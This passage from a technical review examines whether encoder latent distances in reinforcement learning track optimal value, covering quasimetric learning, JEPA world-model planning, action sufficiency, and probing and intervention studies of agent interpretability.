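Subtracting B's code from A's gives (−2, 1, 1), so the distance from A to B is 1. Reversing the subtraction gives (2, −1, −1), so the distance from B to A is 2. The other four distances are also correct. But the Euclidean distance between any two of these codes is √6. The directed distances depend on the formula as well as the encoder, so Euclidean distances alone would not reveal them.

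In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved that the optimal value functions of goal-reaching tasks are exactly the quasi-distances with the sign reversed. With a single fixed goal, V\* can be any function of the state, so it need not have this structure. Their training method pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible, but limits the distance across each observed step to the cost of that step. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart the objects can get.

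The method was tested on MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The true values were computed on a 160 × 160 grid of positions and speeds. All methods learned from random driving, and were scored on a scale where 100 meant optimal control. When trained on many goals, the quasi-distance and a Euclidean version both scored about 96 at reaching the hilltop. Over nine other goals, the quasi-distance scored 85.6 and the Euclidean version 73.3. Ordinary Q-learning with a quasi-distance scored 85.5 on those nine goals, although its value maps missed details of the true ones.

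A more flexible distance isn't always better. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the stricter Euclidean form helps value learning in some tasks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) warns that quasi-distance methods typically make strong assumptions about the value function and can be sensitive to errors in those assumptions.

### Planning by latent distance

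Some agents choose actions directly from latent distance to the goal. Many use a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns each image into a code, and its predictor estimates the next code from the current one and an action. Training compares predicted codes with actual ones, without reconstructing images, and usually includes a term that stops all codes from becoming identical.

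To plan, the agent encodes an image of the goal and samples many action sequences. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead, and the planner scores it by the squared latent distance from that predicted outcome to the goal. The planner then samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats the process several times. The agent carries out the first few actions and plans again. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) describes a version that adds up the distances for the last few predicted codes. In all these planners, latent distance replaces the optimal value.

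Training a world model to predict doesn't by itself make its latent distance a good substitute for optimal value. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied LeWM, the jointly trained world model mentioned earlier, in TwoRoom. For one example goal, it compared the planner's cost at every position with the length of the shortest path. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole environment. Some distant regions had low costs, and in every failed episode the agent got stuck in one of them. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports that latent distance levels off far from the goal in DINO-WM and another model, SD-JEPA.

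You et al. corrected the cost function without retraining the model. They took a sample of training codes, linked each one to its nearest neighbours, and measured distance along the links. For goals 75 steps ahead, this raised the success rate from 27% to 95%. The new cost function also outperformed the old one when a simulator replaced the learned predictor, so prediction errors weren't the main problem. Straight-line latent distance was reliable enough to use between nearby codes, but not between distant ones.

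### Value-guided JEPA

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) instead trained the encoder so that its distances would approximate value. They used a reward of −1 per step and the implicit Q-learning loss, with either a Euclidean distance or a quasi-distance. In half of their versions they trained the encoder first and then the predictor, and in the other half they trained both together.

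In the wall environment, the agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal on the other side. One dataset used small movements and the other used larger ones. In the maze, the agent has inertia, and the test layouts differed from the training layouts. Each dataset had 1,000 random trajectories. The table shows the share of successful plans.

| Encoder training | Wall, small moves | Wall, large moves | Maze |
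|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a term against collapse | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Value, Euclidean distance | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Value, quasi-distance | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Value and prediction together, quasi-distance | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The improvement with small moves is convincing, since each figure comes from 200 tests. The maze results come from only 80 tests, so the quasi-distance's lead of 0.09 over standard training is little more than one standard error. The quasi-distance also did better in the wall environment, where the true value is the same in both directions. Destrade and colleagues suggest that the quasi-distance makes the network more expressive, so better results with it aren't evidence that the encoder learned one-way routes.

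They infer from the imperfect planning that the learned values are inaccurate, especially over long distances, but they didn't compare latent distances with true step counts. Training rarely samples distant pairs, and discounting weakens the signal from them. At γ = 0.99, an extra step changes the value by almost 1 near the goal but by only 0.13 when the goal is 200 steps away.

### Calibrating distances with the true state

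Probes could already recover most of the task state from LeWM's codes, so Hu and colleagues tried to make LeWM's latent distances reflect that state. Their method, SCALE, adds a loss that raises the correlation between latent distances and distances in the true state. At each training step it samples 4,096 pairs of images, half from the same short stretch of behaviour and half from different episodes. SCALE uses the simulator's state during training but only images during planning.

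A control model received the same state information differently, by learning to predict the state from the code. If being able to recover the state from the code were enough for planning, this model should have done equally well. In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between latent distance and state distance on held-out images. Success is averaged over five search budgets and two training runs, for one of the study's two search methods.

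| Task | Match: LeWM | Match: control | Match: SCALE | Success: LeWM | Success: control | Success: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% |

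SCALE improved the match considerably in every task, while the control hardly changed it. SCALE also improved planning over LeWM, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one search method and 0.3 to 11.7 with the other. This is good evidence that the distances themselves matter, except on Push-T, where the control did slightly better than SCALE. The block's position and angle were easier to read from the control's codes, and the control's predictions were slightly more accurate.

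Success improves only modestly compared with the match. A theorem in the paper bounds how much worse the planner's choice can be than the best candidate, but the bound is loose. With 300 candidates, it allows the choice to be almost 3.5 standard deviations worse in squared state distance, even if predictions are perfect and the correlation is 0.99.

State distance can also differ from optimal value. In TwoRoom, two positions on opposite sides of the wall can be a few pixels apart but take many steps to travel between. An encoder that matched state distance perfectly would give them nearly the same code.

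### Progress-JEPA

*Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) gets step counts from logs instead. It adds a directed distance to LeWM, trained to be about j − i from frame i to a later frame j of the same trajectory. The loss also pushes frames from different trajectories apart, and another term trains the predictor to stay accurate over several steps.

They also ran one of the few direct tests against optimal values. For each of 128 goals in TwoRoom, they used a fine grid and the simulator's speed limit to compute the fewest actions needed from each of 16 starting positions. For each goal, they then correlated each planner's cost with these counts. The success rates come from a separate test with goals 25 steps ahead.

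| Distance in TwoRoom | Rank correlation with fewest actions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Euclidean | 0.37 | 97.4% |
| Progress-JEPA, Euclidean | 0.28 | 99.0% |
| Progress-JEPA, directed | 0.71 | 100.0% |
| Straight line between true positions | 0.81 | – |

The directed distance tracks optimal value far better than the Euclidean distance between the same model's codes. But all three planners succeed almost every time, so success at this range is weak evidence of how well a distance matches optimal value. In the last row, straight-line distance ranks most positions correctly despite the wall, which helps explain why SCALE worked so well in TwoRoom.

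On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the directed distance tracked the time between frames better than Euclidean distance did, but planning with it succeeded less often. Over three training runs, its rank correlation with that time was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for Euclidean distance. In the main planning test, planning with the directed distance succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 86% for Euclidean distance. Most of the difference arose after the agent had touched the block, when small errors in position matter. The gap was smaller over five newly trained models, with success rates of 70.9% for the directed distance and 76.4% for Euclidean distance.

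This doesn't show that tracking optimal value harms planning. The Push-T correlation used the time between demonstration frames, which can be longer than the shortest route would take. The correlation may also be high despite errors between nearby states.

### Hitting time as a linear function

Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, propose a different relationship between codes and steps. The hitting time T^π(s, g) is the number of steps that policy π needs on average to reach g from s. They prove that under certain conditions

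$$T^\pi(s,g)=\big\langle\phi(g)-\phi(s),\;\omega_g^\pi\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and ω is a list of weights that depends on the goal and the policy. The main condition is that, for each action, the average next code is a linear function of the current code. A second, more technical condition ensures the codes can represent a constant penalty of 1 per step.

The codes for the three one-way states satisfy the identity. For goal B, the weights are (0, −1, 0). The code for B minus the code for A is (2, −1, −1), and its dot product with the weights is 1, the number of steps from A to B. For goal A, the weights are (−1, 0, 0), and their dot product with the reversed difference, (−2, 1, 1), is 2, the number of steps from B back to A. The two directions can have different step counts because reversing the route changes the weights as well as the sign of the difference.

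The identity makes hitting time easy to read from a code, but it doesn't determine the Euclidean distances between codes. Boock and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, any two representations that satisfy the identity differ only by an invertible linear map. As the earlier rescaling examples showed, such a map can move near neighbours far apart.

Their algorithm also departs from the identity to keep training stable. It uses the Euclidean distance multiplied by

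$$\exp\big(\beta(1-\cos\xi)\big)$$

where ξ is the angle between the latent difference and the goal's weights. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, this factor lies between 1 and 1.22. It can't represent the three-state loop, where one direction takes twice as many steps as the other.

Even this small correction seemed to help. In one of the largest simulated mazes, Park and colleagues' method scored 56.0. The new method scored 65.2 when it searched a graph of logged states using symmetric distances, and 73.8 with directed ones. Directed distances did better in four of the six datasets and slightly worse in the other two. Scores varied a lot across the eight seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

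### Random outcomes

Most of these methods assume that an action always has the same result. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe route of three steps and a gamble. Each attempt at the gamble takes one step and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, otherwise leaving the agent where it was, so the gamble takes 10 steps on average. The safe route is therefore optimal, with a value of −3. But the data will include successful gambles, and the method that pulls states apart then limits the distance to the goal to at most 1, so an agent that relied on this distance would gamble.

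Implicit Q-learning has a similar bias because it favours the best outcomes in the data, whether they came from a good action or from luck. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments in random environments.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, address the problem with a distance based on probabilities. For the best policy, it amounts to

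$$d(s,g)=-\ln\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where T is the number of steps until the agent arrives. At γ = 0.9, the safe route has a length of 0.32 and the gamble 0.75, the same as about seven predictable steps. The distance therefore ranks the two choices correctly. It remains a quasi-distance in random environments, but it is no longer the average number of steps.

### Whose steps the distance counts

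Step counts in a log depend on the policy that produced it. If an agent in the corridor moves left or right at random, it takes an average of 20 steps to get from cell 1 to cell 5, although four are enough. Getting from cell 4 to cell 5 takes eight steps on average, while getting back takes two. An encoder trained on these averages would learn an asymmetry caused by the policy rather than the corridor.

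The same thing happened on MountainCar, where a method that learned from states close together in the logs produced value maps resembling those of the random policy. Bai and Xiong note that their step counts are only upper limits on the length of the shortest route. A quasi-distance doesn't solve this by itself, because probability-based distances obey the triangle inequality even for a poor policy, as Myers and colleagues point out.

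Myers and colleagues start from distances under the policy that collected the data and add constraints that shorten them towards the optimal distances. They prove that this converges if the data cover every state and action, but real datasets rarely do. Destrade and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which wandering trajectories can make neighbouring states look far apart, while expert trajectories are hard to obtain and explore less of the environment.

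## If distances track value, is the policy interpretable?

If an encoder's latent distances closely match differences in V\* over a large, varied sample of states, its codes place states of similar optimal value near each other. This is most useful where no reference critic exists. A researcher can check the match on states with known optimal values, then look up neighbours among states whose values nobody has computed.

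With such a map, the researcher can sort thousands of states into groups without watching every episode. The map can also expose encoder errors, such as placing a robot that is about to fall among safe, high-value states. Two agents' codes may differ in length and orientation, but the researcher can still compare the agents by correlating their distances between the same pairs of states.

### Grouping game states by their codes

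Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, asked people to judge groups of this kind. They trained PPO agents on Procgen games together with a small network that reduces each state's features to two numbers. The network's loss compares how similar each pair of states is before and after the reduction, so states with close features stay close on the two-dimensional map. Eight points on the map serve as cluster centres. Each state belongs to the nearest centre, and training moves the centres towards the states around them. The policy receives the cluster number along with the features. Unlike t-SNE, the trained network always puts a given state in the same place.

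Fifteen people each watched clips sorted by cluster from two of three games and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the mean ratings.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips in each cluster show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the written description of the skill | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the agent's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

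The evaluators clearly found the groups coherent. But they saw no comparison set, such as clusters from an untrained network, and nobody asked them to predict what the agent would do next. The ratings therefore measure how well people felt they understood the agent, which may differ from how well they actually understood it.

The clusters also follow behaviour more than value. In Jumper, where the agent searches a cave for a carrot, one cluster contains states with the carrot nearby on the left or upper left, and another contains states with it nearby on the right. These states probably have similar values, so a map that matched V\* would put them together and lose the distinction that made the descriptions helpful.

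The clusters did help Zhang and colleagues form a hypothesis about the agent. Some states in the carrot clusters showed no carrot, so they suspected that the grouping depended on the on-screen radar, which shows the carrot's direction and distance. They erased the carrot from one image, and the state stayed in its cluster. One image is weak evidence, but they might not have thought to run this test without the clusters. They warn that the groups become chaotic when the policy is far from optimal, and that a few clusters mix two kinds of behaviour.

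### Equal value, opposite actions

Cells 2 and 4 of the corridor are equally good but require opposite steps. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. In the two-level agents it studies, a high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal and passes a short code for it to a low-level policy, which chooses an action from that code and the current state. Designers often train the code to predict value.

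In their simplest example, an agent at position s on a line can step left or right, and the goal g is one step to the left or right. The distance |s − g| is enough to compute V\* exactly, but it is 1 for both possible goals. If the two goals are equally likely, a low-level policy that receives only the state and this distance can do no better than guess which way to step.

A code Z is value-sufficient if the state S and Z together determine the optimal value V. It is action-sufficient if, given S and Z, the goal G adds no information about the optimal action A. The missing information about the action is written I(A; G | S, Z). For any value-sufficient code, Hyeon and colleagues prove that it equals the difference

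$$\underbrace{I(A;G\mid S,V)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{I(A;Z\mid S,V)}_{\text{kept}}$$

The first term is the information the goal gives about the action beyond what the value gives. The second is how much of that information the code keeps. Training the code to predict value does not require it to keep any. In the example on the line, the first term is one bit and the second is 0, so the code contains no information about which action to take.

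The proof writes I(A; Z, G | S, V) in two ways. Because the state and goal determine Z, this quantity equals I(A; G | S, V). By the chain rule, it also equals I(A; Z | S, V) + I(A; G | S, V, Z). If S and Z determine V, then V can be dropped from the last term, and rearranging gives the result.

The researchers then computed the missing information exactly for a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent carries a red and a blue cube to target positions. They used all 120,960 valid state-goal pairs.

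| What the code contains | Missing information about value | Missing information about action |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Only the directions to the cube and the goal | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Only the distances to the cube and the goal | 0 | 0.08 |
| Only V\* | 0 | 0.23 |

They also generated 2,000 random codes and found that success at the task depended much more on missing information about action than on missing information about value. An encoder whose latent distances were exactly proportional to differences in V\* would correspond to the last row. Its actor would be even worse off because it would receive only the code, not the state.

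On simulated robot arms, they compared goal codes trained to predict value with codes trained jointly with the low-level policy. On a cube task with image observations, the value-trained codes had a 5% success rate and the jointly trained codes 53%. With state measurements and four cubes, the rates were 1% and 28%. A badly trained critic is unlikely to explain the gap, because the learned values generally rose along the best routes to the goal. But values that rise in the right order can still be inaccurate, so the grid experiment isolates the cause better than the robot experiments do.

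Using Q\* largely avoids this problem. A code that determines Q\* is also action-sufficient, as long as choosing between equally good actions doesn't require more information about the goal. With two cubes, goal codes learned from Q-values and those learned with the policy both had a 42% success rate. With three cubes, the success rate was 41% for codes learned with the policy, 32% for those learned from Q-values, and 16% for those learned from V.

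These results concern the information in a code, not its distances. Even a code whose distances match Q\* perfectly can put states with opposite best actions close together. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, cells 2 and 4 have opposite best actions, but the Q\* distance between them is only 0.02, compared with 1 between cell 2 and the goal. Anyone who guessed the agent's action in cell 2 from its behaviour in cell 4 would be wrong.

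### How good a state is, but not why

V\* gives each state a single number, which doesn't show why the state is valuable. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tries to recover the reasons by changing specific parts of an observation and recomputing the critic's estimate. Its PPO agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls.

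Mining a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 states, the critic's estimate was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe present than with either or both missing. The critic also relied on a cruder cue, how full the inventory was. In 89% of 10,000 episodes, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes, presumably because a full inventory usually means few first-time rewards remain.

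Even if latent distances tracked value, they would not reveal either rule. An agent that has collected nearly everything and an agent that is about to starve may both have a value near 0 for unrelated reasons, so their latent states would be close together.

### A tidy map of the wrong quantity

V\* also depends on the reward that the designer wrote. In Naderi and colleagues' evaluation, 69% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. This may not be a mistake under this reward, because lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas starving reduces the reward by 0.1 for every point of health lost. Once few achievements remain, staying alive earns little reward. A point of health lost now and regained ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative in 72% of cases, so ending the episode was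 better than continuing by that estimate.

Even if an encoder matched V\* perfectly under this reward, its map would give a healthy agent at the edge of the lava at least as high a value as one on safe ground with nothing left to collect. A better reference critic wouldn't expose the problem, because it would use the same reward. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped ending episodes this way and did better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

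### Matching value without using it

Latent distances can track value almost exactly without showing how the agent chooses its actions. With the value code for the corridor, an actor can play perfectly by using only the second number, which marks the side of the goal. Such an actor ignores the first number, V\*, which accounts for almost all of the latent distance, so it would behave the same way even if the distances didn't track value.

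Language-model agents show a related gap. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles that become visible only from neighbouring cells. For each possible move, a linear probe on the model's hidden state predicted the remaining distance to the goal. In 34% to 58% of the states tested, the probe identified the best move but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. Because the probe learned from the correct answers, it may have combined information that the model never combines when it acts. Either way, we can infer little about the model's choices from a good probe score for value.

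Changing the observation can also test whether a policy uses a feature. *Breaking Habits* (2025) compared action probabilities with and without a key that matters for the task. It found that policies trained on Q-values may not rely on the key, and that policies trained on the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, may be less prone to this.

### An intervention that would test use

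A more direct test changes the value that the code represents and checks whether the action changes as predicted. Let w be the weights of a linear probe for value, and let the columns of U be the weights of probes for features that should stay fixed, such as position. The smallest change to the code that raises the predicted value by Δ and leaves the other predictions alone is

$$\delta=\Delta\,\frac{Pw}{w^{\top}Pw},\qquad P=I-U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

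P removes the part of w that overlaps with the other probes. If nothing is left, no linear change can separate value from those features. In the value code, w is (1, 0) and the probe for the side of the goal is (0, 1), so δ is (Δ, 0). Adding δ to the code for cell 2 raises the predicted value, but the actor described above still steps right, so the test correctly shows that this actor doesn't use value.

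Raising the value of the current state gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. If the agent plans, the researcher can raise the value of one option's predicted outcome, and the agent should switch to that option. If a critic estimates Q-values, the change should raise one action's estimate relative to the others. In cell 2, an actor that follows the critic should step left once the estimate for left has risen by more than 0.19 relative to the estimate for right. The test is informative when the actor has its own head, but in the last layer of a DQN the result is guaranteed, because the agent by definition picks the action with the highest estimate.

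The test also needs random changes of the same size as a control, to show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. The altered code should stay within the range of real codes. The researcher should also remove the value direction, since a policy may react to an artificial push along a direction it doesn't normally depend on.

### What interventions have found

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a language model playing a text maze. A wind carries the agent to a tile worth 15 or −15 points, and in some episodes the game announces this three moves ahead. They found a direction in the model's hidden state that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Pushing the hidden state along this direction changed 3.8% of actions, compared with at most 1% for equally large pushes in other directions. But removing the direction only reduced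 the difference in the model's behavior after good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303.

They repeated the removal test after training the model on mazes with reinforcement learning. Removing value-related directions at three layers reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a policy depend more on value, although the result comes from a single training run and most of the difference remained.

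Luo and colleagues also tried to steer their models, but pushing hidden states along the probe's value directions had small and inconsistent effects. Steering worked more reliably when they compared hidden states for matched grids in which one cell was either free or blocked, and learned how the hidden state changes with the values of the moves. This method raised the weakest model's success rate from 14% to 30% on 100 test maps. Their controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best legal move, which may explain some of the gain.

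*CIVA* (2026) reports the closest result for an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the start. Changes along directions derived from the critic altered a world-model agent's actions far more than changes along random directions did. The policy is therefore sensitive to some of the same features as the critic, but this doesn't show that it selects actions because they have higher value.

The most convincing intervention on such an agent targets plans rather than value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, probes predicted whether the agent would step there again and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one,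 then added the probes' weight vectors to the agent's internal state to make it plan the long route. It solved the level by that route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. The researchers chose the new behaviour in advance, so the results show more than that the agent is easy to disturb.

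In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) grouped nearby codes from an encoder for 7 × 7 Go into 64 clusters and trained a new policy that receives only the cluster number. Assigning a position to a different cluster changed the new policy's move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Since this policy has no other input, the result shows that different clusters often lead to different moves, but it doesn't show that the original agent used the clusters.

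Cluster size was a poor guide to importance. Playing random legal moves in the most common cluster, which covered 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while doing so in a cluster covering 15% lowered it by 48.2 points. Win rates against this opponent are a crude measure, though, because a policy that ignored the board won 97.2% of its games. The geometry also helped little in comparing agents. Among the three that Pravetz trained, the similarity of two agents' clusters didn't predict how well one agent's policy worked with the other's encoder. On the Atari game Breakout, policies restricted to clusters played no better than chance.

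Other experiments change concepts that people can name. In *LICORICE* (2024), switching a door between open and closed in the agent's concept layer changed the agent's behaviour. In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), forcing single concepts on or off in a team combat game cut the win rate from 100% to between 0% and 70%, over ten episodes per setting. A lower win rate shows that the change disrupted the policy, but not that the concept plays the role its label suggests.

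None of these experiments shifts a reinforcement learning agent's compressed representation along a value direction, with its other features held fixed, to test whether the agent takes a specific action predicted in advance. It therefore remains untested whether agents whose representation distances closely track differences in value use that geometry to choose actions.

### Where partial understanding is enough

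A map can be useful without explaining the whole policy. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that although its concepts don't make the policy fully transparent, they let an expert see which high-level information the policy receives and how that information might influence behaviour.

A value map is useful for choosing what to examine. Someone with 10,000 recorded episodes and time to watch 50 can sample from every region of the map, or start with a known failure and look at its neighbours. The map also helps with debugging an encoder, because a state whose neighbours have very different optimal values shows where the encoder has failed to capture something important.

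A representation whose distances track value can even help audit the reward, if a person looks at the states. If a reviewer of the Crafter agent found scenes of a healthy agent beside lava grouped with harmless late-game scenes, they would have good reason to ask why dying carries no penalty.

Predicting what an agent will do next requires information about its actions. Someone who needs to know whether a robot will turn left or right should examine the actor's outputs and test which features change them.
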